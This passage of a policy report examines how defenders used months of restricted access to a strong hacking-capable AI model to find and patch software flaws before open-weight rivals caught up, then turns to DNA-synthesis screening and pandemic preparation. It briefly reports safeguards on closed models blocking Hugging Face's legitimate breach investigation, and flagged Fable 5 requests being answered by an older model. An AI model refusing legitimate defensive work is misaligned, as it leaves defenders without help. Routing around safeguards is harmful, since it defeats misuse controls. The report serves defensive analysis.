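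Ament and colleagues also suggest that makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would remove most of the wait, but it wouldn't help users who are slow to install the update. Anthropic's Windows results also show that a model can work from the finished program. Secrecy is getting harder for open-source projects too, whose developers often discuss flaws among themselves before a fix is ready. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was. If a rumour is enough, an embargo protects users only until word of the flaw gets out.

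Many attackers use a flaw before a fix is available. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack was 63 days in 2018. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025, which means that attacks began, on average, before the patch. A few very early attacks can pull this average down, and it covers only flaws that attackers used. Still, faster patching can't prevent attacks that come before the patch, so for these flaws defenders gain only if they finish the first stage before attackers do.

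### How long installation takes

Suppose that every h months, half of the systems that are still exposed receive the fix. The share still exposed after t months is then

$$s(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

If h is one month, about 3% of systems are still exposed after five months. If h is six months, 56% are. Lengthening the buffer from four months to seven would cut the exposed share from 6% to less than 1% if h is one month, and from 63% to 45% if h is six months.

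The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that every fix is ready on the first day. Defenders who spend the buffer searching for flaws will find some of them near its end. If they find flaws at a steady pace over T months and each fix ships at once, the average share of systems still exposed to a flaw when the buffer ends is

$$\frac{1-0.5^{\,T/h}}{(T/h)\,\ln 2}$$

With five months, this gives 28% when h is one month and 76% when h is six months. The fix for a flaw found in the last week has had almost no time to reach anyone's machine, so starting the search early matters as much as installing fixes quickly.

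The assumption of a constant rate is the weaker of the two. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a different body from the AI testers at CAISI, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company Qualys scans its customers' systems and records how long each listed flaw stays open on each machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* covers 527 million such cases for 2025. The shares in the table are measured, and the half-lives are calculated from them.

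| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open | Half-life since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | |
| 7 | 68% | 21 days |
| 28 | 35% | 22 days |
| 91 | 21% | 82 days |
| 182 | 13% | 147 days |
| 364 | 9% | 317 days |

The constant rate fits the first month well, with a half-life of about three weeks. Patching then slows because organisations patch the easy machines first and are left with the hard ones. By interpolation, about 15% of cases were still open after five months, whereas well under 1% would have been if the early rate had continued. The open share fell from roughly 18% at four months to 12 or 13% at seven.

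The share of cases still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. About 47 million cases remained open, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary by a Qualys researcher (Abbasi, 2026).

Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't keep up. But its customers pay someone to look for flaws, and they have most reason to fix the flaws on CISA's list, so the average organisation may well be slower.

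The phone company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, using data from Qualys and others. According to CyberScoop, the 2026 edition found that organisations needed a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, and that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. Qualys's median is 9 days, probably because Qualys counts single machines, and only those that someone eventually fixed, whereas Verizon counts the time until an organisation has dealt with a flaw everywhere. The 43-day figure matters more to a hospital or a bank, because one forgotten server can be enough for an attacker to get in.

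Patching got worse in 2025 even though people were not working more slowly. Qualys's median stayed at 9 days, but the number of cases rose by 78%, and the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. Finding and fixing flaws faster will add to this backlog unless patches are also installed faster. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches now begin with an exploited flaw, more than with stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Both sets of figures predate Mythos Preview.

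#### WannaCry

The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. The program spread from computer to computer, locked them and demanded a ransom. In England it disrupted at least 34% of the National Health Service's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 or more cancelled appointments, according to the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The Herald reports that the affected machines, most of which ran Windows 7, had not received the update.

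The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the health service's IT arm sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. The warning and the fix came about two months before the WannaCry attack, which still disrupted a third of trusts.

Two months would still be little time to fix software today. In Qualys's 2025 figures, about 27% of cases were unfixed 59 days after CISA listed the flaw. The comparison with WannaCry is rough because Qualys counts from the listing, while WannaCry's two months are counted from the patch.

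### Who has to install the fix

#### Software that updates itself

Browsers are the easiest case. Chrome downloads its updates in the background and applies them when the user restarts it. Google writes that its own work takes a day or two and that waiting for the restart can now be a large part of the delay. It is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Since version 150, Chrome on Apple computers restarts itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open.

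Because each update contains all the fixes so far, installing 500 fixes takes a user no more effort than installing one. The extra flaws that AI finds in a browser therefore add almost no work for its users.

Centrally managed office computers get updates nearly as quickly. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. They calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices had the update.

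#### Company servers

Qualys also looked at 52 well-known flaws for which it could date the first attack. The median time to patch was generally under 14 days for programs on people's own computers, but often months for servers and network equipment.

| System | Median days to patch |
|---|---|
| Veeam (backups) | 116 |
| Oracle WebLogic (business applications) | 125 |
| F5 (network traffic) | 231 |
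| Cisco IOS XE (network equipment) | 232 |

Installing these updates usually means shutting down a system that other people depend on, so companies test them first and wait for an agreed maintenance period. In the meantime, they can isolate the machine or block the traffic an attack would need. This is quicker than patching, and for a system that takes eight months to patch, it may be the only protection available in time.

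The WebLogic flaw shows that extra time is easily wasted. Attackers first used it 71 days after its disclosure, but the average organisation took 242 days to patch it, so even three times as much warning would not have been enough. Some organisations do much better by judging for themselves which flaws attackers will want. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million cases before CISA had listed the flaws involved. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the proportion fixed in advance fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

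#### Open-source projects run by volunteers

Volunteers may find it hard to get access to the best models. Schneier quotes a developer who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. One of Schneier's readers writes that this developer was working with Claude and DeepSeek V4-Pro and had publicly asked to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders.

Even a prompt fix by a volunteer may reach users late. Chrome relies on more than 2,300 outside pieces of software, about 1,700 of which end up on users' machines. When one of these projects fixes a flaw, the makers of every product that contains it have to add the new version and ship an update, which customers then have to install. The fourth and fifth stages therefore happen twice, or more often in a long chain. This may be why cases of Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used building block for business programs, took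 266 days to close on average, even though half were closed within 49 days. Google plans to have Chrome take in new versions automatically, which a large company can arrange more easily than a small one.

#### Hospital and industrial equipment

Equipment that has to keep running takes the longest to fix. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems and medical devices, which may allow updates only in fixed maintenance periods or only from the manufacturer. The software developer jyn, who welcomes the use of AI to find flaws, argues that the hard part is now getting the fixes onto such systems, because this can require a site visit or a careful rollout in steps. Patching one operating system doesn't protect a power grid that runs an old version of another.

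Making these updates faster can also create new dangers. jyn wants critical systems to be updated often but recommends requiring physical access to install the updates, so that an attacker can't send a false one over the internet. A technician would then need more than a week to drive to every substation.

### What fits into four to seven months

In July 2026 AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. That is easily enough time for a software maker with staff and good tools to complete the first four stages, and for browsers and centrally managed office computers to get the fix. It is also enough to patch most company machines, since about 80% of Qualys's cases were closed within three months. A hospital or utility that starts early can also list what it owns, cut old machines off from the internet and test its backups.

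Four months would be just long enough to fix half of the Veeam cases in Qualys's sample. Seven months would not be enough to fix half of the Cisco and F5 cases, where the median is more than seven and a half months. Fixes from the volunteer projects may also still be making their way into other products by then. An extra month would close some of the remaining gaps in these systems, but on the general curve it would raise the share fixed by only about two percentage points for five-month-old flaws.

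Software makers can also make a deeper fix by rewriting code in languages such as Rust, which prevent a common class of memory errors. Google has adopted this as its long-term solution, but the vast majority of Chrome's code is still in C++, and even with AI's help the work won't be finished before other models catch up with the first.

Replacing old systems takes even longer. In 2014 the British government told hospital trusts it was essential to have firm plans to move off outdated software such as Windows XP by April 2015. When the WannaCry attack hit two years after that deadline, the Department of Health still didn't know whether local health organisations were prepared for one, according to the National Audit Office.

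## What defenders did between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

From April to August 2026, about 200 organisations could look for flaws with a model unavailable to the public. Companies with large engineering teams fixed hundreds of flaws. Open-source projects fixed fewer than one in five of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws its models found.

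### Nearly five months

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes its first progress report on Glasswing |
| 9 June | Anthropic opens Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, to the public (unavailable from 12 to 30 June) |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
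| Late June | The Five Eyes security agencies warn about AI-assisted attacks |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |

Z.ai promised to release the GLM-5.3 weights in about two weeks, which points to 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Ament and colleagues also date the release to August. The adaptation buffer for building exploits was therefore 4.7 months, give or take a few days.

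Not every defender could use all 143 days. The June export order cut off Glasswing's partners from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for at least two weeks. Organisations outside the programme had Anthropic's warning but not the model. Attackers weren't completely shut out, because anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5 during the spring and to Fable 5 from July, though both had safeguards. According to Techdirt, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request as possible misuse, an older model answered it instead. The 143 days therefore measure how long it took for a comparable model to become available without any monitoring.

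Governments reacted more slowly than the companies. In early May the White House called in the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, by CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, the administration proposed mandatory vetting of models before release, like the approval process for new medicines. The order of 2 June made the vetting voluntary. Either version would have applied to future models and done nothing about the flaws already in people's software.

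Uren reported in late June that the Five Eyes agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had called on defenders to act because AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. An organisation that waited for this warning had about nine weeks left before GLM-5.3. That was longer than the 43 days a typical organisation needs to patch one flaw everywhere, but too short to replace old equipment.

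### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain essential software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month or so. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The security company Palo Alto Networks put five times the usual number of patches into its next release.

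Anthropic did not say how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but it gave more detailed figures for open-source software. It used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by hand. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 as high or critical.

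One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, so that a fake site looked genuine. The library's developers have fixed the flaw.

Most of the other flaws stalled before they were fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the totals reported and fixed by 22 May. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, made a later count as the programme approached its fifth month (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

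| Open-source flaws | 22 May | About 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last cell has two numbers because Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixes and its dashboard showed 421. Garrity could not reconcile them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it competes for the attention of the same customers, but it took both figures from Anthropic.

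Even at the higher figure, open-source projects had fixed only about a sixth of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of everything Anthropic's models had found, by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. They fixed about 22 flaws a week from late May to the beginning of September. At that rate, the roughly 1,900 reports still waiting would take more than a year and a half to clear.

Anthropic had not yet told the projects about the other 23,600 findings, some of which are false alarms or duplicates. If half are real, Anthropic knew of more than 11,000 unreported flaws when anyone could download a model capable of looking for them.

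#### Where the work got stuck

Anthropic had not reported these flaws because people first have to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw then takes two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Others asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic sent them 1,129.

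Report quality also matters, because false alarms leave volunteers less time for real flaws. Of the five findings cURL's maintainers received from Mythos Preview, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Among flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, the project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic's report arrived.

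In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that outsiders could not check the data. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is sound, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the secrecy also meant that only Anthropic, whose product found the flaws, could count them.

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maker 90 days before publishing it, which is too long for a buffer of this length. A project that received a report after 30 May could still have been within its 90 days, and unpatched, on 28 August. A researcher who expects a comparable open model in five months therefore has a reason to ask for faster fixes, though volunteer maintainers may not be able to deliver them.

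Companies that fix their own code moved much faster, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, more than 20 times as many as the open-source projects had fixed by 22 May. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, but it suggests having staff responsible for the code mattered more than having the most powerful model.

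These counts don't measure how many users installed the fixes. Qualys's records from 2025 suggest that about a third of machines would still be exposed four weeks after a fix, and a fifth after three months.

### Mozilla's April

Mozilla published both what it found in Firefox and what it fixed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. Mozilla therefore made about as many fixes in April as in the previous 14 months for which it gave figures combined.

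Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 flaws in Mozilla's April work, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Outside researchers reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods. Two other flaws in the April work were 15 and 20 years old.

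More than 100 people wrote code for this effort. Mozilla had prepared before Mythos Preview arrived. After Anthropic sent it a batch of flaws in February, Mozilla built a system in which an AI model looks for a flaw in one file, writes a test that triggers it, and passes the result on to be checked and fixed. Mozilla developed the system with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, then switched to Mythos Preview.

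According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. But Mozilla also improved its system over the same weeks and credits both the system and the new model, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the restricted model. A company with the same system and only the public model would probably have found fewer flaws than Mozilla did for Firefox 150, but more than Mozilla found in February.

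Some of Mozilla's older work proved more useful than individual fixes. Researchers had repeatedly escaped from the browser's *sandbox*, the closed-off process that handles web pages, by tampering with objects that the more trusted part of the browser relied on. Mozilla had changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects, and its logs showed AI models trying this route many times and failing.

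Five months later, GLM-5.3 still broke into six versions of Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment, partly through a flaw that Mozilla had not known about. Either the April search missed that flaw or newer code introduced it. Mozilla had written in the spring that it had not found every hidden flaw. Its fixes removed hundreds of flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have looked for, but left enough for a determined attacker to succeed.

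### Who had access

Glasswing later took in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OpenAI had a similar programme for defenders, called Daybreak. In June, OpenAI made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse security work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important tests. Organisations had to register with each company to use its strongest hacking model.

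Even with these programmes, most hospitals, water companies and small software firms had no access. For many of them, it would have been of limited use. A hospital doesn't write its own operating system, so if it found a flaw there, it could only tell the maker. It would still need a patch and someone to install it. Access matters more to volunteers who maintain widely used code and to small security teams that investigate attacks.

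Hugging Face needed such help in July, when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. According to Axios, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help with the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model that a follower had released in the middle of the buffer.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai copied parts of Glasswing when it announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a group of launch partners would get access first and that only verified users would be able to use the most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai also offered to audit selected open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of model weights.

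The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security firms Qi An Xin, Venustech and DarkNavy. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), tests with these partners had confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai announced this total on the same day as the model, so the search must have started before the two weeks began.

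Patching one serious flaw from Glasswing takes two weeks on average. A project that heard from Z.ai on 14 August could perhaps have written a fix by the 28th, but few of its users would have installed it by then. The delay was more useful for testing the model's safeguards, though Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the model after release.

The delay also covered only the larger model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash but not yet those of the larger model. Paying subscribers could already use the larger model through Z.ai's service. Once Z.ai published those weights, they spread quickly, and the model's download page shows 410,074 downloads in one month.

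### Attacks after the release

In early October, more than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that little had visibly changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, with more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. He was responding to people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals.

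About two weeks later, a serious flaw turned up in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use it to take over the computer running a site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects accounts from the people involved. Several groups had found the flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. PHP's developers planned to publish a fix on 21 October, and on 16 October they brought in Dan Lorenc, whose company supplies ready-made copies of PHP. His team found the flaw that night by giving a leading model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP.

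Amazon saw attackers using the flaw from 17 October, four days before the planned fix. The secrecy then ended more than six hours early. The discussion site 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the Internet Archive went offline for part of a day while its staff used Claude to write fixes for old versions of PHP. The flaw was 14 years old, and someone had noticed it in 2024 but not thought it important.

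The damage is harder to establish. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described an attack on a European government agency in which the intruders reached password data and login secrets within two hours. The format of their commands suggested that they were using an AI agent. Unit 42 first linked the break-in to the PHP flaw but later withdrew the link, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The security firm CYFIRMA found a suspected North Korean group probing 216 vulnerable computers, many of them in government, finance and aviation. Neither finding shows which model, if any, the attackers used.

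GitLab, a service on which programmers store and review code, had trouble three times:

- On 20 August, Arghire (2026), in *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, reported attacks soon after the publication of a flaw that let outsiders delete public projects.
- On 11 September, Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, described attackers using another flaw a day after it became public.
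- On 30 October, Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reported that hackers had used a flaw with the highest possible severity rating against the makers of a version of Linux.

The August attacks began before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so attackers were already this fast without them. An attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents also began before then. Researchers described it in the week of Z.ai's announcement.

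The October news can also look worse than it was. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight problems from about a week. They include the flaws in PHP and GitLab, but also a set of Linux vulnerabilities that someone had posted in the wrong group chat. A successful search by defenders would also increase the number of published flaws, so a rise is weak evidence that attackers are winning. Successful break-ins are better evidence. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automatically written news summary, reports that Microsoft blamed a Chinese-aligned group for a break-in at the software company ConnectWise. The group had used an open AI attack tool against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft accounts, and sometimes got high-level access in under three hours. Such a tool needs a model to run it, but the summary doesn't name the model.

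Lambert revisited his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He still largely agreed with it but was nervous, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of forced change in the software industry.

### Why the damage was limited

By the end of October, GLM-5.3 had been available for two months, and no attack had reached the scale that the strongest warnings described. Several explanations could be true at once.

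Defenders may have removed many of the flaws that attackers would have used. This fits Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before GLM-5.3 existed, and Chrome, which resisted GLM-5.3 in Epoch AI's experiment. It doesn't fit PHP, where a flaw that a leading model could find in one night was still open seven weeks after the release. Glasswing's work on open-source code led to at most 421 fixes from 26,153 findings, too few to explain why so little happened there.

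Attackers may be slow to adopt AI. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued this in July, before GLM-5.3 came out, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe 2026). He wrote that skilled attackers have little reason to hurry because they can already get into almost any organisation with their old methods, while defenders have every reason to hurry because they are losing. He also noted that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years without transforming crime. Mozilla's experience partly supports him, since a well-staffed company took from February to April to build a system that made good use of these models. A criminal group starting in September might have needed at least as long. If Saxe is right, attacks should keep rising through the winter even without a better open model, and the first two months would be a poor guide to the danger.

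Some attacks may not have come to light. CYFIRMA described the suspected North Korean group as scanning slowly and abandoning each hijacked machine as soon as anyone blocked it, so ordinary alarms are unlikely to go off. A victim of Epoch AI's Firefox attack would have noticed only a web page loading. Even Unit 42, which had observed the intruders' commands, could not confirm how they had got in. Hidden attacks probably explain part of the small number of known attacks, but they can't explain the absence of the most feared kind, since people would notice a blackout or a closed hospital.

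The warnings may also have exaggerated what the models can do. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, and Barry puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking overall. Lambert points out that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit is only one step of an attack, since an attacker also has to get people to visit a malicious page. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to beat it in several tests. If older tools could find the same flaws, Mythos Preview was less special than Anthropic suggested, but attackers also had those tools before the buffer began.

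The October evidence fits best with slow attackers and a real but narrow improvement in large companies' software. The GitLab and PHP cases suggest that the weak points are now delays in repairing known flaws, and old code that nobody had examined closely. On 28 April, Martyna Chmura had similarly forecast more attacks on known but unpatched flaws over the following months (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

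### What a rule would have changed

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, saying that no one, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. A law requiring this would have added nothing in April. There is no comparison case in which a less careful developer reached the capability first.

The closest available comparison is between Mozilla and the open-source projects, which received findings from the same model over the same months. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release. By 22 May, the open-source projects had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. At their summer pace, an extra month would have produced about 95 more fixes, with about 1,900 reports waiting. To fix many more in that month, the projects would have needed more people to check reports and write patches.

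## Preparation outside software: biology, testing and institutions

Defences against a dangerous pathogen consist mostly of laws, factories, stores of equipment and monitoring networks, which companies can't deliver in a weekly update as they can with software. Governments have to put much of this in place before an outbreak.

Toner lists four preparations for AI models that could help someone make a pathogen: screening purchases of materials such as synthetic DNA, investing in vaccines and drugs, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. She calls the list a sketch and says she is not a biosecurity expert. She thinks the buffer for known pathogens had begun by 2025. By a rough estimate, open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4 in biology at some point between August 2025 and March 2026, which left less than a year for the four preparations.

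### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA from a company by sending it the sequence they want, and some make their own with a benchtop synthesiser. Screening means comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. A chatbot can explain how to build a virus but can't supply the material, so researchers regard synthesis as the key point at which to stop misuse, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

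Governments have known for 20 years that people can buy pathogen DNA from commercial suppliers that don't vet orders adequately. A buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA this way in 2006, and the United States has been working on rules since then.

| Date | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | The health department publishes voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers |
| 29 April 2024 | The White House makes screening a condition of federal research funding |
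| 26 April 2025 | Planned start of the first stage, covering sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a revision or replacement within 90 days |
| 13 October 2026 | Planned start of the second stage, which would have lowered the threshold to 50 nucleotides |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | The replacement comes fully into force |

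*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the dates for the two planned stages. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement arrived 15 months after its deadline. In the meantime, the health department told researchers on ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the government would revise or replace the framework.

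The order to rewrite the rules was issued in May 2025, the same month Anthropic introduced its first stricter biological safeguards. The new policy will be fully in force 29 months later. By the estimate above, a comparable open-weight model will have been available for 19 to 26 months by then.

The new policy is stronger than the 2024 framework, under which suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. Suppliers must now screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified tool hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

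But the policy binds only people who take federal money, and an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens is done without it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports more criticisms from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Both still thought screening worthwhile. Screening makes the work harder for a lone amateur, the person governments fear an AI model would help most, but does much less against a skilled team.

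A law could cover every buyer. NTI wants Congress to pass one early in the session that begins in January 2027 and to give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even if Congress does this, the rules might not exist before early 2028.

#### Britain and the European Union

*Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, by the research organisation RAND, compares three ways to spread screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and mandatory rules. Britain has chosen voluntary guidance and the United States funding conditions, while the EU is attempting mandatory rules.

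The UK government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024, following a promise in its 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The guidance asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, to have customers update their details every 18 months. Suppliers can ignore it without penalty. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

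The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed that December, would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins report that fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue and that adoption is expected in 2027. The bill also covers clinical trials and food safety, so disputes over those and other provisions delay the screening requirement. In June 2026, ministers disagreed about how long drug companies should keep their monopolies, according to the headline of Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). The Commission plans to pay for the act from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

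New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although large suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry consortium and say they screen orders.

#### Why it takes years

Opposition explains little of the delay. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and companies that make DNA, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins instead point to a change of president, cuts to the health department's staff and budget, and a Congress that passes few laws. An extra month of warning about an AI model would have removed none of these obstacles.

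Screening is a good candidate for early work because most of it doesn't depend on knowing the threat. Customer checks, records and procedures for reporting suspicious orders are the same whichever pathogen an attacker chooses. The list of dangerous sequences depends more on the threat, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that a list would miss. NIST will therefore have to keep updating its tests after the rules are in force.

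Some advocates measure progress by how well screening works. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

### Vaccines

Work on a vaccine against a new virus can't begin until scientists have its genetic sequence. For a pathogen that an attacker has altered, they probably won't have the sequence until people have started to fall ill, so a long adaptation buffer doesn't let the work begin any earlier.

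COVID-19 vaccines are the fastest developed so far for a new disease. Scientists published the virus's sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna gave the first volunteer its vaccine on 16 March, 65 days later. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. Years of earlier research on related coronaviruses had helped, and the next virus may come from a family that scientists know less well.

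In 2021 the G7 group of rich countries backed the *100 Days Mission*, the goal of having safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, trials, manufacturing and authorisation took 261 days after the first vaccine doses were prepared. AI that designs vaccines faster can save at most the two months before that, which went to designing the vaccine and preparing those doses. To reach 100 days, governments and companies would need trial sites, agreed trial plans and factories ready before the outbreak.

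They can do much of that during a buffer. Toner suggests building the capacity to scale up production quickly, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antivirals. Production capacity depends on money and construction, so its schedule is fairly predictable. Scientists have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades, and nobody can plan for that discovery to happen during a buffer.

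Known pathogens are an exception. If a government worries that a novice could make a listed virus, it can buy a vaccine, if one exists, before anyone makes the virus.

### Masks and disease monitoring

Masks protect against airborne pathogens in general, so a government can buy them without knowing which one is coming. The work is simple, but the quantities are large. In March 2020 American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would use 3.5 billion N95 masks (a type that filters out fine particles) in a year, and that the national stockpile held about 1% of that. The health department then announced plans to buy 500 million over 18 months.

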